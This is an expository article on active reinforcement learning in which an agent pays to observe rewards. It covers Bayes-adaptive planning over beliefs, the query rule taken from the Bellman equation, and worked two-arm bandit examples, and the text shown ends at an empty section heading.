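# Bayes-adaptive planning for reinforcement learning with paid reward queries

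## Background: acting when seeing the reward costs money

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In active reinforcement learning (ARL), the agent earns a reward from every action but sees that reward only if it pays a fixed price. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, illustrate the price with a medical trial of two treatments. The treatments are cheap, but having doctors judge whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the average results of the two treatments differ by very little, and if doctors have judged every patient, the evaluations have cost £1 million. One more evaluation might help show which treatment is slightly better, which would benefit later patients, but at some point the expected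 gain falls below £5,000 and another evaluation is not worth buying. Standard methods for running such a trial ignore this price and decide whether to keep experimenting based only on the estimated difference between the treatments.

The same cost arises wherever people supply the reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, describe tasks such as driving in a busy city or holding a conversation, where a reward function is hard to write in advance and a person may have to judge the agent's actions as they happen. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, give the example of content moderation, where the material changes quickly and no automatic signal shows whether a decision was right.

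Krueger and his co-authors first presented ARL in 2016 at a workshop on interactive machine learning (its talks are listed in NeurIPS's *Poster Spotlight Talks 1*) and put the paper online in 2020. A precursor, *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014), studied a game against an adversary in which the learner pays a cost c for each reward it observes. Schulze and Evans later recast ARL as planning over the agent's beliefs and solved it approximately with tree search, which simulates many possible futures.

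### States, actions and bandits

Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, whatever came before. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use an online shop as their running example, and it serves for the rest of the vocabulary too:

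- The **state** is what the shop knows about a customer, including what is in the cart, and the **action** is the product that the shop suggests next.
- An **episode** is one visit, from the customer's arrival to the checkout.
- A **policy** is a rule for choosing actions, such as suggesting a case to anyone with a phone in the cart.
- The **return** is the sum of the rewards, here the total profit. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

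A multi-armed bandit is a reinforcement learning problem without states. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several levers, or arms, each with its own unknown payout rate, and has to find the good ones by pulling them. In the shop example, the arms are advertisements, and the agent shows one to each arriving customer, who buys or does not. The medical trial is a bandit with two arms, one per treatment. The number of rounds is the horizon, T, and in ARL the agent knows it from the start.

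Even in an ordinary bandit, where seeing the reward is free, an agent has to choose between the arm that looks best and arms it knows little about. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with two successes. An agent that always plays the arm with the best average will probably play the first arm forever, although the third might well be better and five tries are too few to tell. Trying the third arm again probably means earning a little less now, but what the agent learns can help it in every remaining round. That lost reward is all the agent gives up to learn, because it sees the result of every pull for free. In ARL, the agent pays separately to see the reward and can pull an arm without looking.

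### The protocol

An ARL problem, as Schulze and Evans define it, is an MDP plus one number, the query cost c, which is greater than zero and in the same units as the reward. The agent knows the states, the actions, the horizon and c. It does not know the rewards, and it may not know the transition probabilities either. Each step t then runs as follows:

1. The agent picks a pair (iₜ, aₜ). Here aₜ is an ordinary action, and iₜ is 1 if the agent queries, that is, pays to see the reward of this action, and 0 if it does not.
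2. The environment produces a reward rₜ and a next state. The agent earns rₜ and sees the next state, whether it queried or not.
3. If iₜ = 1, the agent also sees rₜ and pays c. If iₜ = 0, it pays nothing and learns nothing about the reward.

The return is the sum of these net amounts over all steps:

Return = Σₜ (rₜ − iₜ · c)

Suppose that the cost per query, c, is 0.5, that three rounds bring rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and that the agent queries only in the first. Its return is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The agent has observed only the first reward, so it cannot calculate its return or detect that the second round added nothing.

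Since the next state is always visible, an agent can learn the environment's transitions without paying for queries. Krueger and colleagues point out that in some problems the best agent therefore learns the transitions before querying any rewards, so that it can choose its later queries better. A bandit has no transitions to learn, so an agent that pulls a seemingly inferior arm without querying the reward gives up expected reward and learns nothing.

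Krueger and colleagues state two simplifying assumptions of this protocol. The agent sees a queried reward immediately, and it can query only the action it is currently taking. The first assumption fits the medical trial poorly, because doctors may need months to judge a treatment, and many more patients will have received one of the two treatments by then. Immediate answers also require someone to be on call, which is expensive. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a query cost that varies with the situation could account for this, but that would not help where the agent acts much faster than any person can respond.

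Because an agent can only query the reward of its current action, it cannot go back and buy the fortieth patient's result later. To learn the reward of a distant state, it has to travel there. Krueger and colleagues consider this restriction natural when the person judging sees things that the agent's description of the state leaves out, since the judgement then depends on being present. If the description included everything relevant, the agent could just as well ask about past or imagined situations.

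Other work relaxes different parts of the set-up. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, August 2026) studies bandits in which the price of an observation depends on the action. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) covers environments where some rewards are visible only under certain conditions, such as when a human supervisor is in the room, and others may never be visible. In ARL, an agent can see any reward by paying c when it acts.

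### Beliefs as counts

To judge whether a query is worth its price, the agent must represent its uncertainty about the rewards. A Bayesian agent does this with a belief, a probability distribution over the rewards' possible values. Its belief before any observation is the prior, and its belief after an observation is the posterior. To compute the posterior with Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each possible value by the probability of the observation given that value, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

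For a coin-like reward, which is 1 with some unknown probability p and 0 otherwise, the whole calculation comes down to counting. The usual prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

An observed success has probability p, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by p, which raises α by one. An observed failure multiplies it by 1 − p and raises β by one. Russo and colleagues note that α and β are therefore called pseudo-counts, as though the agent had started with some successes and failures already recorded. The mean of the distribution, α / (α + β), is the probability that the agent assigns to a success on the next pull.

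In their bandit test, Schulze and Evans gave their agents the prior Beta(0.5, 0.5) for each arm, which has a mean of 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. One observed success changes it to Beta(1.5, 0.5), with a mean of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, while one observed failure lowers the mean to 0.25. The change is large because the prior has the weight of only one observation. A belief based on more evidence hardly moves. At Beta(600, 400), the mean is 0.6, and one more success raises it to about 0.6004. Later queries of the same arm therefore tend to shift the belief less than early ones, though each costs the same c.

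In ARL, only queried rounds enter the counts. If an agent has pulled an arm fifty times but queried it twice, its belief about the arm's reward rests on two observations. When there are more than two possible outcomes, as when predicting the next state, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta and keeps one count per outcome. The next-state counts grow at every step because the agent sees the next state without a query.

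### Why the decision needs planning

The query decision is easy when the cost c is very low or very high. When c is close to zero, the agent can query every time and use any ordinary reinforcement learning method. When c is very large compared with the return the agent can expect, it should never query and should act on its prior. How large c must be depends on the horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1 and T rounds, information is worth at most T, so the agent should never query at a price above T. In practice, the limit is well below T.

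Between these extremes, standard exploration methods such as optimism and Thompson sampling fail. Optimism adds a bonus to the estimated reward of poorly known actions and acts as if the inflated estimates were true. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of rewards at random from the belief and acts as if that set were true. Both are good at deciding which arm to try, but neither can lead the agent to pay for a query. They plan as though the rewards were already known, and an agent that knows the rewards would only lose c by querying.

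A more promising idea is to estimate what a query is worth and compare the estimate with c. The obvious estimate, how much one more observation would improve the next choice, is short-sighted and makes the agent stop querying too early. Krueger and colleagues explain that a single observation usually does not change which arm looks best, so on its own it seems worthless.

For example, suppose that arm A is known to give an average reward of 0.8 per round, arm B is unknown with the prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), and the query cost c is 0.5. One success on B would raise its mean to 0.75, still below 0.8, and a failure would lower it. The agent would return to A either way, so a single query has no value. Two successes in a row would change B's distribution to Beta(2.5, 0.5), with a mean of about 0.833, making B the better choice. The agent gives this a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

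One plan is to query B once, query it again if the first result is a success, and switch to B for good after two successes. The first pull of B costs 0.5 for the query and 0.3 in forgone reward. The second costs 0.5 for the query and 0.05 in forgone reward, and the agent makes it with probability 0.5. The expected total cost is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.075. The expected benefit is 0.375 × 0.033, or 0.0125, in each round after the second. The plan therefore beats playing A throughout once the horizon exceeds 88 rounds. In expectation, it is ahead by 1.4 at 200 rounds and behind by almost 0.5 at 50 rounds. Plans that keep querying B for longer may do better still, and finding the best one requires working out what the agent would do after every possible sequence of results.

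The timing of queries also matters. In a bandit, an agent that doesn't query starts the next round with the same belief and one fewer round in which to use any information. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then stop altogether, so the remaining problem is deciding when to stop.

In an MDP the agent also has to choose where to query, because some rewards cannot influence any decision. Suppose every episode begins in a state with only one available action, the agent cannot return to that state before the episode ends, and the reward there carries no information about any other reward. Krueger and colleagues call such an action unavoidable. The agent earns its reward once per episode under every policy, so paying to see that reward is a waste, however uncertain the agent is about it. A query is worthwhile only if some possible answer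 would change the agent's later actions, and the change would increase its reward by enough and for long enough to recover c.

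## Turning the query decision into planning over beliefs

If we include the agent's belief in its state, ordinary planning methods can compute the value of a query. Learning then changes the state, and a query is an action that costs c and usually leads to a different belief.

### Belief as part of the state

Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace the idea to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959, before reinforcement learning was a field. Duff and Barto's example is a person who has two biased coins and twenty flips to divide between them, and who wants as many heads as possible. The coins never change, but the best one to flip next depends on the record of heads and tails so far and on how many flips remain. Bellman and Kalaba therefore defined the state as the current state of the process paired with an "information pattern" that summarises what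 the past has revealed about the process. Duff and Barto call this pair a hyperstate. A bandit has no states of its own, so its hyperstate is just the information pattern.

*Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (Silver, 1963) is an early treatment of paid information. In its main problem, a decision-maker can buy observations of a random process before deciding whether to use it, whereas an ARL agent buys information as it acts. A separate part of the work covers processes with unknown rewards.

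Martin (1967) wrote a book on the subject, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*, which began as a 1965 MIT thesis. Kurano (1972), in *Discrete-Time Markovian Decision Processes with an Unknown Parameter*, credits Martin, among others, with the Bayesian analysis of such problems. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, kept the full Bayesian formulation, an MDP over hyperstates, and looked for ways to approximate its solution. Duff calls this MDP a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP).

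### Building the BAMDP

The first step in turning an ARL problem into a BAMDP is to replace the state s with a hyperstate (s, b), where b is the agent's belief about the rewards and, if they are unknown, the transitions. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) uses (s, h) instead, where h is the history of everything the agent has done and seen. The two forms are equivalent because the prior and the history together determine the belief. Beliefs are more compact, since many histories lead to the same one. When rewards are like coin flips, for example, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the belief.

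Next, each ordinary action a becomes two actions, (0, a) without a query and (1, a) with one, so a bandit with K arms has 2K actions. The medical trial has four actions because each of its two treatments can be given with or without a doctor's evaluation.

The agent needs something to observe when it does not query, so Schulze and Evans introduce a null reward, written ⊥. After an unqueried step the agent adds (0, a, ⊥, s′) to its history, where s′ is the next state, and after a queried step it adds (1, a, r, s′). The belief update ignores ⊥, as Bayes' rule requires. The agent decides whether to query before the reward arrives, so an unqueried action produces ⊥ with probability one under every possible reward function, and multiplying by one changes nothing. If a supervisor tended to stay silent after bad results, ⊥ would be evidence about the reward and the agent could not ignore it. A null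 reward also differs from a reward of zero, because an agent that recorded ⊥ as zero would count every unseen success as a failure.

The last step is to specify where each action leads. The agent does not know the true transition probabilities, but it can predict them by averaging over its belief. Consider a two-state process, like the one Duff and Barto use, in which an action either keeps the process in its current state or moves it to the other. If the prior for staying is Beta(1, 1), the predicted probability of staying is 1/2. After one stay the belief is Beta(2, 1), and the predicted probability of staying again is 2/3. The prediction changed because the hyperstate did, even though the true probability is the same. The agent can calculate the prediction for every hyperstate in advance.

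In the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), the choice to query determines whether the belief changes. Suppose the belief about an arm's reward is Beta(0.5, 0.5). Pulling the arm with a query leads to Beta(1.5, 0.5) or Beta(0.5, 1.5), with probability 0.5 each. Pulling it without a query leaves the belief unchanged, with one fewer round left. The immediate payoff is the expected reward under the current belief, minus the query cost c if the agent queries.

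The agent therefore knows the BAMDP completely even though it does not know its environment, and in principle it can solve the BAMDP like any other MDP. In Guez and colleagues' version, the agent knows the rewards and is unsure only about the transitions. Schulze and Evans extend the belief to the rewards, which requires adding only the null reward.

The best policy in the BAMDP is the Bayes-optimal policy. Guez and colleagues note that, on average, it cannot do better than a policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment. It does equally well if, for example, the prior puts all its weight on the true environment. How well it performs also depends on the prior. If the agent starts out almost certain that a good arm is worthless, the Bayes-optimal policy may never query that arm's reward.

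### The Bellman equation and the query rule

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it. In a problem with a known horizon, the agent can solve it backwards from the end. With no steps left there is nothing more to earn, so V₀ = 0. With n steps left,

Vₙ(s, b) = maxₐ { r̄(s, a) + max[ E Vₙ₋₁(s′, b₀), −c + E Vₙ₋₁(s′, b₁) ] }

The symbols have the following meanings:

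- Vₙ(s, b) is the highest expected return the agent can get in n steps, starting in state s with belief b.
- r̄(s, a) is the expected reward of action a in state s under the belief b.
- b₀ is the agent's next belief if it does not query, and so sees only s′. b₁ is its next belief if it queries, and so sees both s′ and r.
- E is the average over the possible next states and rewards, weighted by how likely they are under b.

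The outer maximum chooses the ordinary action, and the inner maximum chooses whether to query it. The expected reward r̄ is outside the inner maximum because the agent earns the reward either way. The averages are inside it because, in Krueger and colleagues' setup, the agent must decide whether to query before it sees the next state. If it could wait, it might query only when the next state made the reward worth knowing, and its expected return could be higher.

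Both b₀ and b₁ are updated on s′, so the agent learns equally much about the transitions whether or not it queries. The two beliefs differ only because b₁ is also updated on r. If the prior treats rewards and transitions as independent, an unqueried step leaves the belief about the rewards unchanged. If the prior links the rewards of different actions, observing r may also change the belief about actions the agent has never tried, and the equation includes this benefit.

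The query rule follows from the inner maximum. For an action a, let

Gₙ(s, b, a) = E Vₙ₋₁(s′, b₁) − E Vₙ₋₁(s′, b₀)

Gₙ is the expected gain in future value from seeing the reward. The agent should query if Gₙ is greater than c, should not if it is less, and can do either if they are equal. Krueger and colleagues give the same condition and call the gain the expected value of sample information, a term from decision analysis.

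Both values in the formula for Gₙ assume that the agent acts optimally afterwards, including when it decides whether to query again. A first query can therefore be valuable because it makes a second one worthwhile, as in the two-successes plan with the Beta prior in the background section. This assumption also limits the gain from querying now, because an agent that waits can still query in the next round.

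With one step left, V₀ is zero for every belief, so the gain is zero and the agent should not query the reward. The gain is also zero for an unavoidable action (defined in the background section).

The rule determines only whether to query a given action. To choose the action, the agent compares the whole expression in braces across actions. It may pull an arm with a lower expected reward if the gain from seeing the result, minus c, exceeds the difference in expected reward.

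### A worked example with two arms

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm B either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. The agent's probability that B gives 1 starts at 1/2 and becomes either 1 or 0 after one query of B, so only three beliefs can occur.

If the agent learns from a query that B's reward is 1, it pulls B in all n remaining rounds and earns n. If it learns that B's reward is 0, it pulls A and earns 0.5n. If it never queries, both arms have an expected reward of 0.5, so it expects to earn 0.5n whichever arm it pulls.

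If the agent queries B in the first of n rounds, it expects a reward of 0.5 and pays c. In each of the other n − 1 rounds it then earns 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, which is 0.75 on average. Querying is better than never querying when

0.5 − c + 0.75(n − 1) > 0.5n

which simplifies to n > 1 + 4c. At the start n equals the horizon T, so with c = 0.5 the query pays when T is greater than 3. The table gives the values for this price.

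| Rounds left (n) | Expected return, never querying | Expected return, querying B now | Gain from seeing B's reward (Gₙ) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Do not query |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Do not query |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 4 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | Query B |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.75 | Query B |
| 10 | 5 | 6.75 | 0.75 | Query B |

The gain stops growing at 0.75, although the advantage over never querying keeps increasing. With five rounds left, an agent that does not query now can still query in the next round, with four left. Its expected return is then 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75, compared with 3 if it queries now. Waiting lowers its expected return by 0.25 because it plays one more round without knowing which arm is better. This equals the gain of 0.75 minus the price of 0.5. The comparison is the same for any longer horizon, so the agent should query in the first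 round if it is going to query at all.

The required horizon also depends on p, the probability the agent assigns to B being good. If p is below 1/2, one query of B beats never querying when n > (1 + 2c)/p − 1. If p is above 1/2, the condition is n > 1 + 2c/(1 − p). With c = 0.5, the horizon must exceed 19 rounds for p = 0.1 but only 11 for p = 0.9. The agent is 90 per cent sure which arm is better in both cases, but it loses less on the first query when it favours B. It would have pulled B anyway, so it loses only c. An agent that favours A loses c plus an expected 0.4 in reward from pulling B instead of A.

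### Why the gain is never negative

None of the gains in the table is negative, and this is true of every ARL problem. Before its price, a look at the reward can be worthless but never harmful, because the agent can always ignore what it saw. The mathematical form of this argument is that the value function Vₙ is convex in the belief. Suppose the agent's belief is a mixture, which puts weight λ on a belief b′ and weight 1 − λ on another belief b″. Convexity means that

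Vₙ(s, λb′ + (1 − λ)b″) ≤ λVₙ(s, b′) + (1 − λ)Vₙ(s, b″)

A complete plan specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations, and it has some expected return in each possible environment. Its expected return under a belief is the average of these returns, weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. Vₙ is the expected return of the best plan at each belief, which makes it a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. In the example with no queries allowed, "always pull A" earns 0.5n whatever p is, and "always pull B" earns pn. The larger of the two is flat up to p = 1/2 and then rises, with a kink where the agent would switch arms.

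The belief b₀, which the agent holds if it does not look, is the average of the beliefs b₁ that it could hold after looking, weighted by how likely each reward is. Bayes' rule guarantees this, since an agent cannot expect in advance that evidence will move its belief in a particular direction. For any next state s′, convexity then gives

E Vₙ₋₁(s′, b₁) ≥ Vₙ₋₁(s′, b₀)

where the average is over the rewards the agent might see. Averaging over the next states as well gives Gₙ ≥ 0. The inequality is strict only if no single plan is optimal after every possible answer. In the example this is the case at p = 1/2, because a reward of 1 makes B the better arm and a reward of 0 makes A the better one.

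The guarantee holds on average under the agent's own belief, so a query can still turn out badly in a particular case. With noisy rewards, a lucky result from a poor arm can lead the agent to choose that arm for the remaining rounds. The agent's prior already includes the chance of such misleading results, and the average gain is still at least zero.

### Why common exploration rules never buy information

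Optimism and Thompson sampling never query because they plan as though the rewards were known. The two-arm example, with ten rounds and c = 0.5, shows how much reward the agent loses as a result.

Half the time, a Thompson sampler draws an environment in which B pays 1. The payoffs in that environment are 0.5 for A, 0 for A with a query, 1 for B and 0.5 for B with a query, so the sampler pulls B without a query and doesn't observe the reward. Otherwise, it draws an environment in which B pays 0, and it pulls A without a query. After ten rounds, its belief that B pays 1 is still 1/2, and it has earned 5 in expectation, compared with 6.75 for the Bayes-optimal policy.

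If an optimistic agent's bonus for B is large enough to change its choice, the agent pulls B, again without a query. In an ordinary bandit, the observed rewards would soon correct its estimate. Here the agent observes no rewards, so a bonus based on observed rewards never shrinks, and the agent pulls B in every round. If B's reward is 0, the agent earns nothing and never learns that B is worthless.

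A temporal-difference learner, such as Q-learning, has no model of the environment. It keeps a score for each action in each state and moves that score towards the reward it receives plus the score of the next state. Querying an action does not change its reward or the next state of the environment, so the correct score for an action with a query is always c below the score for the same action without one. As the scores become accurate, the learner stops choosing queries, and Schulze and Evans point out that it then fails wherever some actions need many queries. Such learners usually also take some actions at random, so they will sometimes query, but these queries do not depend on what the information is worth.

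Planning with average values has the same defect. This method replaces each unknown quantity with its mean under the belief, solves the resulting MDP, and repeats this after each observation. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 report in which Cozzolino and others warned that the method does not trade off immediate gain against information, so it may never discover a good policy that looked bad at first. In ARL, it will also never make a paid query.

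The Bellman equation shows what these methods have in common. If a method gives the future the same value x whatever the agent has learned, the inner maximum becomes max[x, −c + x]. This equals x for any positive c, so the method never queries.

Some algorithms pay for information without planning over beliefs. Krueger and colleagues classify the ARL bandit as a partial monitoring problem, in which the learner's feedback need not reveal its payoff. Research on these problems usually measures regret, which here is the reward the agent loses compared with always pulling the best arm without querying, plus what it spends on queries. In the worst case, the regret of the best possible algorithm grows in proportion to n^(2/3) over n rounds, compared with n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit. The difference arises when two arms are almost equally good. An ordinary learner loses only the small gap between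 the arms each time it tries the worse one, while an ARL agent pays the query cost c each time it observes a reward. Partial monitoring algorithms aim for the best growth rate, which c does not affect because it is a constant. They therefore ignore whether c is 2 or 50, even though this can decide whether a query is worth buying when the number of rounds is limited.

### The reward function as a hidden state

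The same problem can also be written as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the full state and has to infer it from observations. In ARL, the hidden part of the state is the reward function, along with the transition probabilities if these are unknown, and it never changes. After each step the agent sees the next visible state and either the reward or a blank. The standard way to solve a POMDP is to turn it into an MDP whose states are the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. For ARL, this MDP is the BAMDP, so methods developed for POMDPs can be applied to it. For example, the tree search BAMCP uses root sampling, which came from a POMDP planner.

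Two earlier lines of work treated questions to a person as actions that carry a penalty in a POMDP. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, considers software that has to make a decision for a user without knowing what the user wants. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1. A query asks the user to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst outcome otherwise. Choosing the certain outcome suggests that its utility is at least l, but users sometimes answer wrongly, so the answer only changes the probability that this is true. For example, suppose all utilities are equally likely at first, l is 0.5 and one answer in ten is wrong. If the user chooses the certain outcome, the probability that its utility is at least 0.5 rises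 from 50 to 90 per cent.

Each question has a cost, representing the user's time and effort. The program can ask any number of questions, but it earns no reward while asking, and the process ends as soon as it makes a decision. An ARL agent also has to consider the reward it gives up by choosing an action in order to query that action's reward.

Boutilier chose the POMDP formulation because an earlier method, which valued each question in isolation, could stop asking too early. To save computation, he calculates the value of a query under a mixed belief as the average of its values under the components of the mixture. His proof that this is exact is flawed because it treats the value of a mixed belief as equal to the average value of its parts, while convexity implies only that it is no higher than that average. In the two-arm example with ten rounds left and c = 0.5, an agent that knows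 B is good can expect 10, and one that knows B is bad can expect 5. The average is 7.5, but an agent that does not yet know which is true can expect only 6.75. The shortcut can therefore overstate the value of a belief, though the POMDP formulation does not depend on it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement* (Doshi, Pineau and Roy, 2008) studies agents, such as dialogue systems and robots, that do not know their rewards, their transition probabilities or how their observations relate to the state. It treats these unknowns as additional hidden state. The agent can ask an expert a "meta-query", for example whether going to the coffee machine is the best thing to do now. If the expert says no, the agent proposes its next-best action, and so on until the expert agrees. The answers reveal which action is right but give no reward value. The agent learns from them by reducing the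 weight of models that would have recommended a different action.

Like a query in ARL, a meta-query has a fixed price, but Doshi and colleagues do not plan when to ask, noting that solving the POMDP with meta-queries as ordinary actions quickly becomes intractable. Their agent instead calculates each action's Bayes risk, the expected loss over the possible models from taking that action now instead of the best one. If even the lowest Bayes risk exceeds the price, the agent asks. They acknowledge that without meta-queries the agent would never act to reduce its uncertainty about the model.

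This rule protects the agent from mistakes that do lasting damage, because the calculated loss includes that damage. But the rule assumes that uncertainty about the model will disappear after the current step, so it ignores the value of an answer in later rounds. In the two-arm example, either arm is wrong with probability 1/2, and a wrong choice loses 0.5 in that round. The Bayes risk is therefore 0.25 however many rounds remain. At a price of 0.5, an agent following this rule would never ask, although the Bellman equation favours paying when at least four rounds remain.

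## Exact solutions: a case that can be solved, and why larger ones cannot

The agent can use the Bellman equation to decide whether to query, provided it can evaluate the equation at every hyperstate it might reach. For a two-armed bandit, this takes a few lines of arithmetic for short horizons and a fraction of a second on a computer for longer ones. For an MDP with five states and three actions, the table of hyperstates is already too large for any computer to compute. Bandits are easier partly because their queries all come in one block at the start.

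### In a bandit, every query comes first

In their argument for this, given in the background section, Krueger and colleagues assume that information is never worth less when more rounds remain. The same conclusion follows from an exchange argument without that assumption.

Suppose a plan pulls arm a without a query in one round and queries arm a′ in the next. The unqueried pull gives the agent no information, so the agent already knows before that pull that it will query a′ next, and it can swap the two rounds. In either order, its expected total over the two rounds is r̄(a) + r̄(a′) − c. It has also seen one reward from a′ by the end of both rounds, so it can continue with the same plan.

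The agent loses nothing by swapping, and it now knows the result from a′ when it makes the unqueried pull. If the result makes another arm look better than a, it can pull that arm instead. Because the number of rounds is finite, repeating the swap eventually moves every query ahead of every unqueried round.

With a positive query cost, the original plan is strictly worse than the best one. Suppose the agent postpones the unqueried pull until after all the later queries and chooses the arm using its final belief. If that belief sometimes favours an arm other than a, the new plan earns more than the original. If it never does, the agent could have pulled a throughout and saved the cost of the queries. A Bayes-optimal agent in a bandit therefore never queries after a round without a query.

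This turns the bandit into a stopping problem. In each round, the agent either queries one of the K arms or stops querying for good and pulls the best-looking arm until the end. The Bellman equation becomes

Vₙ(b) = max{ n · maxₖ μₖ, maxₖ [ μₖ − c + E Vₙ₋₁(b₁) ] }

where μₖ is the mean reward of arm k under the belief b, and b₁ is the belief after seeing the result. The agent now chooses among K + 1 options instead of 2K actions, and the value of stopping is a simple product.

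The proof fails in an MDP because the state changes between the two rounds. The agent's first action takes it to a new state, where it then queries. If it queried first, it would do so in the old state, where the same action may earn a different reward and lead to a different state. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore alternates between unqueried steps and queries in Late Fork, a small environment from Schulze and Evans in which only the last step of an episode offers a choice.

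Part of the argument still holds if the agent knows the transitions and every episode starts the same way. The agent then learns nothing from an episode without queries, so it can postpone that whole episode until after a later one with queries. If the agent does not know the transitions, even this weaker version fails, because the agent can learn where actions lead from an episode without queries.

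### Two arms worked by hand

Schulze and Evans tested their planners on a bandit with two coin-like arms, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on each arm and a query cost of c = 0.5. They state that the Bayes-optimal agent would query when the horizon T is 12, but do not calculate the shortest horizon at which it would. The calculation below uses only the Bellman equation and is not from their paper.

If the agent never queries, it expects 0.5 in every round, or 0.5T in total.

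If the agent queries one arm once, in the first round, its expected reward minus the query cost in that round is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A success raises that arm's mean to 0.75, and the agent keeps pulling it. A failure lowers the mean to 0.25, and the agent switches to the other arm, whose mean is still 0.5. The two results are equally likely, so the expected reward in each later round is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. The expected total over T rounds is 0.625(T − 1).

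Both plans earn 2.5 at T = 5. At T = 6, the single-query plan earns 3.125 and the other earns 3.

To confirm that the agent should not query at T = 5 or below, we also have to rule out plans with more queries. An agent that knew both payout rates would always pull the better arm. Two independent draws from Beta(0.5, 0.5) differ by 4/π² on average, and their midpoint averages 0.5. The better arm lies half the gap above the midpoint, so its expected payout rate is 0.5 + 2/π², or about 0.703. *Knowledge Is Reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) uses the same kind of full-knowledge upper bound to limit the value of future information.

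Complete knowledge is thus worth about 0.203 per round. The first query provides 0.125 of this, and further information can add at most the remaining 0.078, whether the first query found a success or a failure. With a horizon of five, at most three rounds follow a second query, so that query could add no more than 0.24, which is less than its price. The shortest horizon at which the Bayes-optimal agent queries is therefore T = 6.

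### What it costs to postpone a query

At T = 15, never querying earns 7.5, and querying once in the first round earns 8.75. If the agent instead pulls without querying in the first round and queries in the second, its expected return is 0.5 + 0 + 13 × 0.625 = 8.625, only 0.125 less than if it queries in the first.

| Horizon (T) | Never query | Query once, in round 1 | Query once, in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
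| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.375 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.125 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.625 | 5.5 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 8.625 |
| 20 | 10 | 11.875 | 11.75 |

The loss from waiting stays small however long the horizon is. Dropping the last round of the best plan for T rounds leaves a possible plan for T − 1 rounds and gives up at most 0.703, the expected payout of the better arm. One extra round therefore raises the best possible return by at most 0.703. An agent that waits has one less round of informed play but still earns 0.5 while waiting, so it loses at most about 0.203.

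The alternative to querying now is usually querying in the next round. At T = 15, the total benefit of querying is 1.25, but querying in the first round instead of waiting for the second gains only a tenth of that. A planner that mistakenly waits once therefore loses little, but one that makes this mistake ten rounds in a row loses the full 1.25, because querying has no net benefit with only five rounds left.

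A planner that averages simulated returns can easily miss such a small difference. The return from pulling one arm for 15 rounds has a standard deviation of about 5.5 under this prior, mainly because the arm may be good or bad. Even after 1,900 simulations, the average has a standard error of about 0.125, as large as the difference the planner has to detect.

### Looking beyond the next query

After the first query, a short-sighted agent falls into the trap described in the background section. Suppose the first query was a success, so the tested arm has a mean of 0.75 and the other arm 0.5. A second success would raise the tested arm's mean to 0.833, and a failure would lower it to 0.5, equal to the other arm's, so the agent can keep pulling the tested arm either way. Querying the other arm is no better, because a success would only raise its mean to 0.75, equal to the tested arm's.

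The same happens if the first query showed a failure, because no single further result would let the agent gain by switching arms. A planner that values one query at a time will therefore stop querying after the first, even if thousands of rounds remain.

A longer plan does better. After the first success, the agent queries the same arm again. If that second query fails, both arms have a mean of 0.5, and the agent queries the other arm before it commits. If the second query succeeds, it stops at once. With 23 rounds left after the first query, the expected return is

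0.25 + 0.75 × (22 × 0.833) + 0.25 × (21 × 0.625) ≈ 17.28

compared with 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 for stopping. The 0.25 at the start is the expected reward of the second pull minus the query cost. With 22 rounds left, the two plans tie at 16.5.

None of the other possible continuations justifies a second query any earlier, so the Bayes-optimal agent queries exactly once for T = 6 to T = 22. The table's figures for a first-round query are therefore its exact expected returns over that range. If the first query succeeds, a second is optional at T = 23, and the agent always makes one from T = 24.

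Short-sighted planning loses more reward as the horizon grows. At T = 100, a planner that stops after one query earns 61.9, while an agent that can make up to three queries can earn at least 64.2. If the first query shows a success, the agent follows the plan above. If it shows a failure, the agent queries the other arm, and if that fails too, it queries one of the two arms again.

### Counting the beliefs

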